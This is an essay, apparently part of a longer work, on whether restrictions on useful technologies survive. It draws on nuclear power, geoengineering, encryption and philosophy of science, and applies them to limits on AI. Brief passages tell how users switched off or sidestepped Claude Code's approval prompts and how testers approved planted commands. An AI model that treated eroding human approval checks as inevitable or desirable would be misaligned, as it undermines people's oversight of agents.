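Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, completed three case studies, and the one with the largest sums is on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counteract global warming. Heninger looked at the most discussed method, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

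No single actor would receive that whole benefit, so Heninger also estimated the gains for particular actors. A large country might gain a net $10 billion or so a year, at most 1% of the world's gain. A coastal city could build levees for the same price or less. The net benefit for the biggest oil companies looked marginal.

Opposition to geoengineering began at the research stage. Until 2006, publishing on it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Scientists tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, which made public money scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against the experiments.

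Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it, while Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of their reactors by 1990. The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones. Heninger's nuclear study, also part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), attributes this to safety rules that grew steadily stricter and sometimes changed during construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

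AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of the three studies, rounds this to a factor of ten and attributes it to safety oversight. Wages and plant designs also changed between the two decades, so comparing them can't show that the rules caused the whole increase. But South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so the technology isn't inherently that expensive.

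Heninger estimated what Americans gave up by supposing that, under different rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. Moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, and prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. The direct saving compared with natural gas, though, would be "marginal".

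The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that they would have saved one to eight months and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life, or 720,000 years of life for each month.

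Supporters proposed challenge trials in March 2020. Researchers in Britain infected the first volunteers about a year after the pandemic began, when regulators had already approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

### What held them back

AI Impacts attributes most of this restraint to social norms, particularly norms against breaking regulations. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the American drug regulator, it would have suffered more than a fine: it would have lost its standing among doctors and researchers, and might not have survived as a company. An oil executive who secretly paid for geoengineering to protect his business would look like a villain.

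Regulators also have more reason to refuse than to approve. The public blames them if something they approve goes wrong, gives them little credit if it goes well, and seldom notices what it loses when they refuse. An official who could lift a restriction may therefore gain nothing by doing so, even if everyone else would gain a lot.

Restrictions can also keep a technology from improving. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as technologies usually do. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led to fewer new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn, and nuclear power remained too expensive to compete in many places. Opponents of geoengineering similarly object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, although showing this would require experiments.

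The pressure that usefulness puts on a restriction can fall over time, because people have less reason to want a forbidden technology that engineers never get to improve.

According to AI Impacts, the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody a little, but no electricity company can charge for it. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling their vaccines two months earlier, because demand was not going away.

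### The pressure since 2023

Interest in geoengineering has grown. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. A start-up called Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage.

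From 2024 to 2026, many American state legislatures introduced bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research on solar radiation modification and its deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

The basic science is still unsettled. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that six decades after the first papers, nobody knows whether the world could ever use sunlight reflection responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* estimates that the three phases of research needed before any monitored cooling would cost about $370 million to $1.4 billion in total. A large country that expected to gain $10 billion a year could easily afford that, so cost alone doesn't explain why governments haven't done the research.

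In the United States, nuclear power is now under direct usefulness pressure, much of it from AI companies that need electricity. President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025. His orders called for quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf describe "unprecedented pressure on regulators" from AI companies' claims that they need energy urgently, and warn that the government may end up accepting more public exposure to radiation.

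Looser rules won't quickly undo the effects of the old ones. Developing a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years, as AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* points out. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* The second reactor was much cheaper than the first because the builders had learned from their mistakes, according to AEI's *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*. That supports AI Impacts' view that people get better at building reactors by building them. Meanwhile, most new data centres that generate their own power use gas.

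### Mechanize's reply

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, exempt technologies with close substitutes from their claim and argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute. They think cases like nuclear power reveal little, because a country without reactors can generate electricity from coal, oil, gas or dams instead.

Proponents of the argument accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. The Guardian notes that nobody has cloned a human being, although it has been technically possible for over a decade. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine regularly presented cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote there that fear of clones was "just another form of racism".

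Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades, or even centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage. Only about one generation has passed since it became feasible, so its absence is weak evidence about technologies that bring immediate benefits. This is reasonable if the advantage is a country full of cloned geniuses. But a fertility clinic could charge for a clone as soon as the baby was born, or earlier, and no clinic has built a business on it. Perhaps few parents want a clone when other fertility treatments exist, in which case cloning had a substitute as well.

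Proponents prefer to test the argument on technologies that gave a large, quick advantage. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than the alternatives, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad, and industries grew elsewhere in Europe and in the United States. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but failed to stop Protestantism from spreading. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, but the technology spread around the world in software anyway.

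### Checking the encryption case

Encryption is the closest of these to AI, since it is also software. Barnett and colleagues write that the government classified it as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted mandatory backdoors through a device called the Clipper Chip, but that all these efforts collapsed within five years.

Supporters of the argument are right that restrictions on encryption failed, but they overstate some of the details. Phil Zimmermann, the best-known developer involved, wrote an encryption program called PGP that spread abroad over the internet. He was under criminal investigation for about three years, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The Clipper Chip, which the US government announced in 1993, encrypted phone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. Private buyers did not have to use it, and most chose not to.

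The export limits on encryption were older than the Clipper Chip and outlived it. The government relaxed them in stages but didn't let American companies sell most strong encryption abroad until 2000. Even then, it still reviewed many products and banned sales to certain countries.

Usefulness pressure explains well why the United States loosened its export rules on encryption. American software companies were losing foreign sales to competitors that could offer stronger encryption, and they lobbied for years to change the rules. The rules also had little effect by then, because anyone abroad could download a program such as PGP. The case supports the statistical version of the claim and shows how hard it is to restrict something people can copy for free. It supports the universal version less strongly, since some of the limits survived.

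### Was there much temptation to resist?

Barnett and colleagues are right that some of AI Impacts' cases involve less temptation than the headline figures suggest. The estimate of trillions from geoengineering is for the middle of the century. In its summary, AI Impacts finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed the method while warming still costs fairly little, but finds the lack of research harder to explain. American utilities had little financial reason to fight for reactors once gas was cheap. Health Policy Watch reported that critics of covid challenge trials argued that plenty of people were catching the virus anyway, so ordinary trials were a workable substitute.

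Germany is a better example of a country giving up a technology it was tempted to keep. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it decided to close its reactors, which were already built and cheap to run. Heninger cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduced risk of accidents and the avoided waste were worth about $0.2 billion a year. Germany went ahead anyway and shut its last reactors in April 2023. It could afford to and had other sources of electricity, but the loss was certain and immediate.

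The best evidence against the universal version may be the ethics boards for medical research, which are in the background of the third case. In 1974 Congress passed the law that created these boards, and they still decide what researchers may do to volunteers. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so a company that could skip the safeguards would keep much of the savings. Yet the safeguards have survived half a century in a very profitable and highly competitive industry. They also resemble a limit on AI more closely than a ban does, because they restrict how companies develop drugs without stopping development.

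Barnett and colleagues chose Mechanize's examples from cases in which restrictions failed, just as AI Impacts chose cases in which they held. Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons, a partial substitute for having their own. The record therefore supports the claim that somebody will build an overwhelmingly powerful technology, but not that everybody who could build it will.

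Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI start-up, makes a different objection to the point about substitutes. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and that renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it through years when it wasn't. If restrictions last longer where there is a substitute, then people who want a restriction to last can try to build one. Bengio's work on a safer kind of AI is an attempt at this. (Drago also complains that Mechanize's exemptions make its claim impossible to refute, which is a separate problem.)

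### Projects that nobody remembers

Maas gives a much longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

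He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, while cancelled projects get a brief mention at most. Those who do learn of a cancelled project tend to assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise the state would have raced to build it.

This bias is probably real, but a list of abandoned projects has the opposite bias. Many projects are abandoned because they are bad ideas, and counting them as restraint would make restraint look more common than it is. Maas acknowledges that it is hard to tell the motives apart. In some of his cases, officials thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they had. Political infighting ended others, and concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few. The nuclear-powered aircraft,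 for example, was abandoned because of both cost and risk. Very few of these projects count as restrictions that survived strong usefulness pressure, though Maas still thinks the record of restraint is better than narrow self-interest would predict.

### If a restriction ends after fifty years

If the American reforms succeed and companies are building reactors cheaply by 2035, the restrictions that stopped construction in the late 1970s would have lasted more than fifty years. Someone who believes that usefulness pressure defeats every restriction could count this as support, because the restrictions would have fallen in the end.

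Whether the restriction on new reactors failed depends on its purpose. If it was meant to prevent accidents until engineers had safer designs, fifty years may have been enough, and ending it would be a success. If it was meant to keep new reactors out of the country permanently, it would have failed, though only after lasting two generations. The reason for ending it also matters, because a regulator that relaxes a rule when new reactors are safer has not given in to usefulness in the same way as one that relaxes it because data centres need power.

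Delay is worth less if the danger is permanent and a single lapse would be catastrophic. If unrestricted AI would kill everyone, a fifty-year restriction would give people fifty more years of life. That is a great deal, but it only postpones the catastrophe unless somebody uses the time to make AI safe.

### What the lasting limits had in common

These cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to measure how much each feature matters. But the limits that lasted differ from those that didn't in several ways that fit how usefulness pressure works.

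| | Limits that lasted | Limits that fell | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains from lifting the limit | Mostly the public, as with clean air or earlier vaccines | Those breaking or fighting the limit, such as software exporters | Developers and their customers |
| How easy it is to evade | Hard, as with reactors | Easy, as with software and machine designs | Hard for training the largest models, easy for copying a finished one |
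| Substitutes | Gas, coal, ordinary vaccine trials | Few or none | Depends on the limit |
| Progress while the limit is in force | Slow | Continues elsewhere | Usually continues |
| Who can lift it | Officials who would take the blame for harm | Officials under pressure from industry, or nobody, once copies had spread | Often the developer |

Medical ethics rules are an exception to the first row, since drug companies would gain directly from ending them. The rules have lasted anyway, supported by strong norms and cautious officials.

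Geoengineering is easier to restrict than its low price suggests. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a plan to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. The plan would require at least a hundred specialised aircraft. Only ten states could manage this, and only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

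Training the largest AI models also takes enormous facilities, which should make it easier to restrict than encryption was. But AI Impacts' summary notes that a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can tell that a company is building a nuclear plant. Once trained, a model is a set of files that somebody can steal or publish.

Maas finds other differences that make AI harder to hold back. Some abandoned technologies needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. Several companies are developing AI, and they sell products at every stage. Public aversion also helped end some projects, but in 2022 he judged it weaker for AI. The taboo on geoengineering held while the field was tiny, whereas a great many people have already built careers in AI.

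The features vary between limits as well as between technologies. Most of them count against a ban on developing advanced AI. A rule that hospitals must test a diagnostic system before using it has more in its favour, because a health regulator can enforce it, officials would be blamed for a bad approval, and doctors can work without the system in the meantime. The approval prompts in Claude Code had almost nothing in their favour, since any user could switch them off and save time immediately.

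AI Impacts also argues that if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a limit as effective as the one on nuclear power would not be enough, because France built its reactors anyway.

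## Could any observation count against the claim?

Ethics boards have restrained medical research for half a century, at considerable expense to drug companies. Someone who believes that people will eventually abandon every costly restriction can accept this and reply that people will still abandon the boards later. The same reply will be available however long the boards last, so their survival can never refute the belief, and perhaps nothing else could either.

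### "Every" and "eventually"

Written out in full, the universal version is that for every restriction *r* with a usefulness cost, there is a time *t* at which people abandon *r*:

∀*r* ∃*t* Abandoned(*r*, *t*)

Nobody can refute the claim by waiting, because it sets no deadline and a restriction that stands today could fall tomorrow. Observation can't prove it either, since it covers every restriction, and the next one may hold even if a thousand have fallen.

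The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins examined claims of this form, which he called "all-and-some" statements, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). He was a follower of Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. Watkins compared "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate". People can test the claim about mothers because they know where to look. An umbilical cord once joined each person to their mother, and somebody who had started life in a test tube without a cord would be a counterexample. People have no such guidance for finding a soul-mate, so a lifetime of failed searching doesn't count against that claim.

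A deadline can make a claim about the future refutable. Watkins imagined a man looking for a cure for a disease. If the man believes that three years of hard research will produce a cure, three years without one would prove him wrong, but no number of failures could refute the belief that a cure exists. Similarly, the example of the ethics boards refutes the claim that people abandon every burdensome restriction within twenty years, but not the claim that they eventually abandon every one.

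Watkins also showed how a claim loses its content as its limits widen. If there is a mermaid in a stretch of sea that you can search completely, you will find her. If you can search only a random tenth of it, your chance is 10%, and it keeps shrinking as the sea gets bigger. The same applies to time limits. Suppose a restriction is certain to fall within the next *N* years, with each year equally likely, and you watch it for ten. Your chance of seeing it fall is 100% if *N* is 10, 10% if *N* is 100, and 1% if *N* is 1,000. With no limit on *N*, the claim gives you no reason to expect to see the restriction fall.

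A restriction's survival can still be evidence against the claim if a proponent says how quickly restrictions fall. If restrictions that reduce usefulness had a 5% chance of falling each year, one would have less than an 8% chance of lasting fifty years, so the survival of the ethics boards would be surprising. The proponent could then say that the yearly chance is closer to 0.5%, which makes the chance of lasting fifty years about 78%. The boards count against the faster rate but not against the universal version of the claim, which doesn't include a rate.

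Taken literally, the universal version is also false for the mundane reason that a restriction can end without being abandoned. This happens when a company shuts down a chatbot with all its limits still in force, or when one restriction is replaced by another, as when auto mode replaced Claude Code's approval prompts. A proponent presumably means something broader, for instance that somebody will eventually remove the last restriction in each line of replacements and put nothing in its place. These counterexamples don't refute that claim, but it has no deadline either.

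A claim that can't be refuted can still be meaningful. Watkins pointed out that "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "Gold is insoluble", so it does tell us something about the world. The universal version of the usefulness argument likewise contradicts the prediction that nobody will ever clone a human being. Watkins called the more influential claims of this type "haunted-universe doctrines", after the haunted house, where a strange noise at night seems to confirm the ghost but a quiet night never disproves it. He returned to the subject in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958), where his examples include historicism, the belief that history follows fixed laws, according to Banno's 2020 synopsis of the same title on a philosophy forum.

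### White swans

Watkins thought that examples which fit a universal claim are worth very little by themselves. To find out whether all swans are white, he wrote, you should ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen a swan that wasn't white, rather than how many white ones he has seen.

Much of the evidence for technological inevitability consists of confirming cases. Barnett and colleagues note that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and that two men on different continents discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in the same year. These cases show that inventions often arrive soon after the groundwork is ready. But they can't show that every useful invention does, because patent records don't include inventions that nobody made.

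Drago offers a different kind of counterexample. The peoples of ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians explain this by their lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. The example counts against the idea that people always adopt a useful technology soon after they have the means. It doesn't show a restriction surviving, because nobody is known to have forbidden carts.

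### Four ways to explain away a survivor

Defenders of the universal version have four replies to an apparent counterexample.

1. "Not yet." The restriction still holds, but it will fall later. Barnett and colleagues say something like this about human cloning. Drago expects to hear it about the Mesoamerican wheel too, since Mexico City is now full of cars.
2. "It cost little after all." The restriction lasted because nobody was losing much by it. The point that countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas is a reply of this kind.
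3. "It survives in name only." The rule is still on paper, but it no longer changes what anybody does. Gwern's suggestion that Google Maps has become a "secret agent" has the same effect, since it turns a successful tool into an agent.
4. "Its replacement shows the pressure." The restriction gave way to a less burdensome one, so usefulness won after all.

Each of these replies can be true in a particular case, but a person who is free to use all four can explain any outcome. If a restriction goes and nothing replaces it, the claim was right. If something does replace it, the replacement is evidence of the pressure. If it stays but no longer limits anybody, it exists only in name. If it stays and does limit people, either they lose little by following it or it hasn't fallen yet.

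The reply that a restriction has "not yet" fallen is the hardest to test. *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) takes an example from Watkins's work that has the same problem: "For every metal there is a melting point." If a metal is still solid at 3,000°C, its melting point may be higher. A chemist could make the claim testable by adding a theory that predicts each metal's melting point. Someone who says "not yet" about a restriction would need a similar theory that predicts when restrictions fall.

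### Usefulness judged by the outcome

Drago mainly objects to the reply that a restriction gave up little of value. He argues that Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues' company, holds an unfalsifiable position because it judges a technology's usefulness by whether and when people developed it. By that standard, anything people could have developed but didn't can't have been decisively important. He says Mechanize treats technologies that arrive before there is a market for them in the same way. His example is the Moon landings, which by his account Mechanize dismisses as useless. Drago answers that the space programme gave integrated circuits a stable early market.

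Barnett and colleagues give two standards for usefulness that don't depend on whether a technology gets developed. Without such standards, their claim would only be that people develop the technologies they develop. The first standard is whether a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Anyone can look up the price of electricity from gas, for example. The second is how quickly the advantage arrives. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, which is reason to think that cloning would be slow to make a country more competitive, whether or not anyone ever tries it.

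Drago's objection about vagueness is stronger. Barnett and colleagues predict that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming" advantages, but they don't say how quick or overwhelming the advantages must be. Suppose a technology would add 5% to a country's output within ten years, and every country declined to develop it. Barnett and colleagues could count this as a refutation, or they could decide that 5% isn't overwhelming. Unless they set the threshold beforehand, the outcome can influence where they set it.

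He also objects that the essay narrows its claim partway through. At first the claim is that technologies appear "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right, but later it covers only technologies with overwhelming advantages. Narrowing an overly broad claim is fine, provided that nobody then uses it as if it were still broad.

### "Exactly as predicted"

In a 2023 discussion on an online forum, two people looked at the same events and disagreed about whether a prediction had come true. Since Karnofsky first raised the subject, one of them had followed the argument that tools become agents, and he had almost accepted it. But he found the language models that had since appeared surprisingly intelligent for systems that showed so little agency. He said that nobody who worried about AI had predicted that gap, and that he would trust their warnings more if their theory made good predictions.

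A defender of the argument replied that the models showed an enormous amount of agency. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and within a few weeks somebody had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. Developers soon gave other models live access to the internet, and start-ups such as Adept formed to turn language models into agents. OpenAI then introduced plugins. The defender wrote that all this had happened "exactly as predicted".

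Neither was obviously wrong, because they were talking about different predictions. The defender had shown that people kept trying to turn tools into agents, as the argument from usefulness would lead one to expect. The doubter was asking how much agency the models had compared with their intelligence. The argument included no date and no measure of agency, so it couldn't be used to tell whether agents were arriving on schedule or late.

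Another participant, who sided with the defender, made the problem plainer. He wrote that developers would add agency to their systems and that it would be useful to some unknown degree, perhaps hugely and perhaps so little that people hardly used it. But that was only the near term, and the same arguments would "keep on applying forever" if they were correct. No near-term result could contradict a forecast that allows for both a huge effect and almost none, and nobody can check the long-term forecast yet.

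Events since then have favoured the defenders. By 2026 agents were common in programming, and the doubter's description of models without much agency was out of date. But the defenders' success would have been more impressive if somebody had written down in 2016 that agents would dominate programming within ten years and remain rare in finance.

The wider debate on AI also involves a disagreement about timing. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think that continued development will inevitably change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about philosophical questions, including how long a period a prediction should cover. They also think that the transformationalists have a heavy burden of argument, which seems right, since "inevitably" excludes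 many more possible futures than "probably" does.

### Trends and the conditions they depend on

Popper objected to predictions of inevitable change for another reason. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he distinguished laws from trends. A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend continues only as long as the circumstances behind it last.

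His example of a causal explanation is a thread that breaks. The general part of the explanation is that any thread of this type breaks under more than one pound, and the particular part is that somebody hung two pounds on this one. It would be a mistake to conclude that threads tend to break over time, since they last if people hang less on them.

The argument from usefulness combines a general decision rule with particular facts. The rule compares an actor's gain from removing a restriction with its expected losses. The facts are how large that gain and those losses are for a given company in a given year. If companies are removing restrictions now, that is a trend, and a change in liability law or a public disaster could end it without changing the decision rule.

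Popper called belief in trends that don't depend on any conditions the "central mistake of historicism". For example, Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines, but Popper pointed out that it would hardly continue in a rapidly shrinking population. To find out what a trend depends on, one has to try to imagine circumstances in which it would disappear. Popper traced the historicist's mistake to a failure of imagination, because the historicist finds such circumstances unthinkable.

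Some people who make the argument from usefulness allow that something could count against it. Gwern accepts that some obstacles could stop the adoption of agents. The participant in the 2023 discussion who thought the arguments would apply forever did later describe one future without agents, in which people used a powerful tool AI to make building them impossible. Barnett and colleagues leave less room for counterevidence. They attribute the course of technology to physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives", and if incentives are unavoidable, no law or agreement can change them enough to matter. But incentives do change, as when a company has less incentive to drop a safety check after a court orders it to pay for an accident.

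Belief in the trend may help sustain it. Fisher and Severini observe that believing in AI's transformative power creates competitive pressure to be first. A company that expects its rivals to drop a restriction may drop its own to avoid being last, and the expectation comes true partly because people held it.

Drago suspects that this is why Mechanize, whose essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers, calls its goal inevitable. He adds that people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't need to do anything. That doesn't follow, because Barnett and colleagues say only that the outcome is fixed, and they want to reach it sooner.

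Popper also argued that nobody can discover a law from a process that happens only once. However carefully you watched a single caterpillar, you couldn't predict that it would become a butterfly. This is a serious objection to laws about the future of civilisation as a whole, since there is only one civilisation to watch. It is a much weaker objection to claims about restrictions, because there have been many restrictions in different companies, countries and industries, and people can compare those that reduced usefulness a lot with those that reduced it little.

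### The case for tendencies

The best defence of the argument is that it describes a tendency, as the sciences often do. Gravity pulls on a book lying on a table even though the book doesn't move. We can tell because a kitchen scale under the book would show its weight.

John Stuart Mill thought that economics had to work like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) recounts, he described economists as treating people as if they cared only about acquiring and consuming wealth, though no economist believed that people were really like that. Mill argued that when several causes act together, one has to study them one at a time and then combine their effects. A later economist, John Elliot Cairnes, wrote that economic doctrines assert what "tends to take place", not what will.

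Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, developed this idea further by arguing that scientific laws describe capacities, which are stable powers that things have whether or not those powers produce their effects. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, illustrate her view with a magnet. A magnet has the capacity to attract steel, but that alone doesn't tell you what a paper clip beside it will do, because something else may be holding the clip in place.

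On this view, a restriction that burdens people can stay in place under constant pressure. But the pressure should still show in what people do, such as complaining about the restriction, lobbying against it, looking for ways around it, or paying more for a product without it. There is plenty of evidence of this kind for AI. Claude Code users wrote standing rules to avoid the approval prompts, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits it still hasn't lifted.

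Philosophers usually discuss such claims as *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") laws, and have argued for decades over whether they mean anything definite. An example is the rule that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, its price goes up. As it stands, the rule is false, because a natural disaster or a mass outbreak of irrational behaviour could upset the market. Economists can't list every possible disturbance. But if they add "unless something interferes" and allow anything to count as interference, the rule will be true whatever happens to the price.

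One premise of the argument from usefulness is that nothing else stops the actor from removing the restriction. If "nothing else" refers to specific obstacles, such as a law, people can check whether they are present. But if it covers anything that turns out to have stopped the actor, the argument proves only that actors remove restrictions unless something stops them.

In *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002), Earman, Roberts and Smith argue that adding "other things being equal" can make a good claim untestable. Earman and Roberts had earlier compared the abuse of such clauses to astrology. An astrologer can say that, other things being equal, your time of birth determines your personality, and that only trained astrologers can tell when other things are equal.

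### When does an exception have a good excuse?

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a way to separate honest uses of the clause from dishonest ones. As Earman and Roberts explain the proposal, every exception to a law must have an explanation, and the factor that explains the exception must also explain something else that neither follows from the exception nor is caused by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes asserting such a law as making a promise to name the interfering factor in each case where the law appears to fail.

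Suppose an economist predicts that a shop will raise its prices when demand rises, but the prices stay the same. If the government has imposed price controls, they excuse the exception because they also explain why other shops' prices are frozen and why inspectors visit them. But if the economist can only say that some unknown force must have held the prices down, that force explains nothing except the failed prediction.

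Applied to the four replies, the condition gives different results depending on how people use them.

A defender of the claim can reasonably say that people gave up little under a restriction because they had a substitute, if there is independent evidence for that substitute. When Americans almost stopped building nuclear reactors, coal and gas plants were already supplying electricity, so anyone could have identified these substitutes beforehand. Their prices also help explain what people paid for power and what utilities built instead. But saying "it can't really have been useful, or people would have used it" is circular when the only evidence is that the restriction survived, because the supposed uselessness explains nothing else.

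Independent figures can also block the excuse. Anyone who says that Germany gave up little by closing its reactors has to dispute the economists' estimate of the cost, or show that the sum was small for so rich a country, rather than infer it from the closure itself.

Showing that a restriction survives in name only requires checking what it does. Anthropic did this for approval prompts with planted commands, most of which the testers approved. Someone who suspects that ethics boards are equally ineffective could count how often they reject studies or require changes. If the boards changed a large share of the studies they review, the excuse that they survive in name only would fail. It would also fail if the only argument for it was that a real restriction couldn't have lasted so long.

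"Not yet" names no interfering factor, so by itself it can't satisfy the condition. It can if the speaker adds a reason for the delay that also explains other things. For example, the time it takes to develop a nuclear plant explains both why looser American rules haven't produced many new reactors and why utilities plan so far ahead. But development time can't explain the delay forever. If the rules stay loose and there are still no new reactors in 2050, something else must be stopping them.

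The reply that replacing a rule shows usefulness pressure is well supported when the people who replaced it say the old rule was too burdensome, as Anthropic did. But a company may replace a rule because it has found a safer one, and then the replacement isn't evidence of that pressure. Restrictions can also become more burdensome, as when Anthropic cut off internet access in its own tests. If Anthropic's switch to auto mode counts as a sign of usefulness pressure, then this decision has to count as a sign that something stronger pushed the other way.

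Earman and Roberts found, however, that Pietroski and Rey's condition accepts absurd "laws", such as the claim that, other things being equal, all spherical objects conduct electricity. A wooden ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains some of its other properties, such as how it responds to heat. The exception therefore has an independent explanation, and so does every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the "law" meets the condition.

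One can construct an equally absurd law that, other things being equal, people abandon every restriction a company announces on a Tuesday. Whenever such a restriction survives, there will be some other explanation, perhaps a regulator or a fear of lawsuits. A defender of the law can then dismiss every exception by saying that other things were not equal, even though the day of the week has no effect on whether a restriction survives.

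Earman and Roberts conclude that the first half of a law must be relevant to the second, and they doubt that anyone can explain "relevant" without already relying on the idea of a law. This is a bigger problem for a philosopher who wants a definition than for someone studying restrictions, who can look for evidence that a loss of usefulness affects whether restrictions last. There is some evidence when people who lift a restriction say they did so because it made the system less useful. Better evidence would be that restrictions that greatly reduce usefulness fall sooner than otherwise similar ones that barely reduce it, while the day of the week on which a restriction was introduced makes no difference.

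Such comparisons don't require a list of everything that might interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of an accident, other things being equal. Researchers can test a claim like that by randomly dividing subjects into two groups and changing one factor in one group. The other factors, including any that nobody has thought of, will then be about the same in both groups on average.

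Even where the condition works, it can't protect the universal version. A claim about a tendency can allow for an exception when an obstacle stops people from abandoning a restriction. But the universal version allows no exceptions, so a permanent obstacle would make it false, even if the obstacle had an excellent independent explanation.

### Survival of the fittest

Critics of the theory of evolution used to make a charge much like Drago's. If "the fittest" means the animals that survive, "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive. Drago himself writes that "proof of fitness comes through reproduction", which is circular in the same way if read as a definition.

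Biologists can avoid the circle by measuring fitness in some other way. Suppose a biologist measures in autumn how closely each hare's winter coat matches the snow, and predicts that the white hares will survive the winter more often than the brown ones. She could be wrong, for instance if the hares' main predator hunts by smell and colour makes no difference.

Her prediction also allows for exceptions. A perfectly white hare can be struck by lightning without refuting it, because camouflage only improves a hare's chances of survival. But if the brown hares survived as well as the white ones over several winters, she couldn't keep attributing the result to bad luck.

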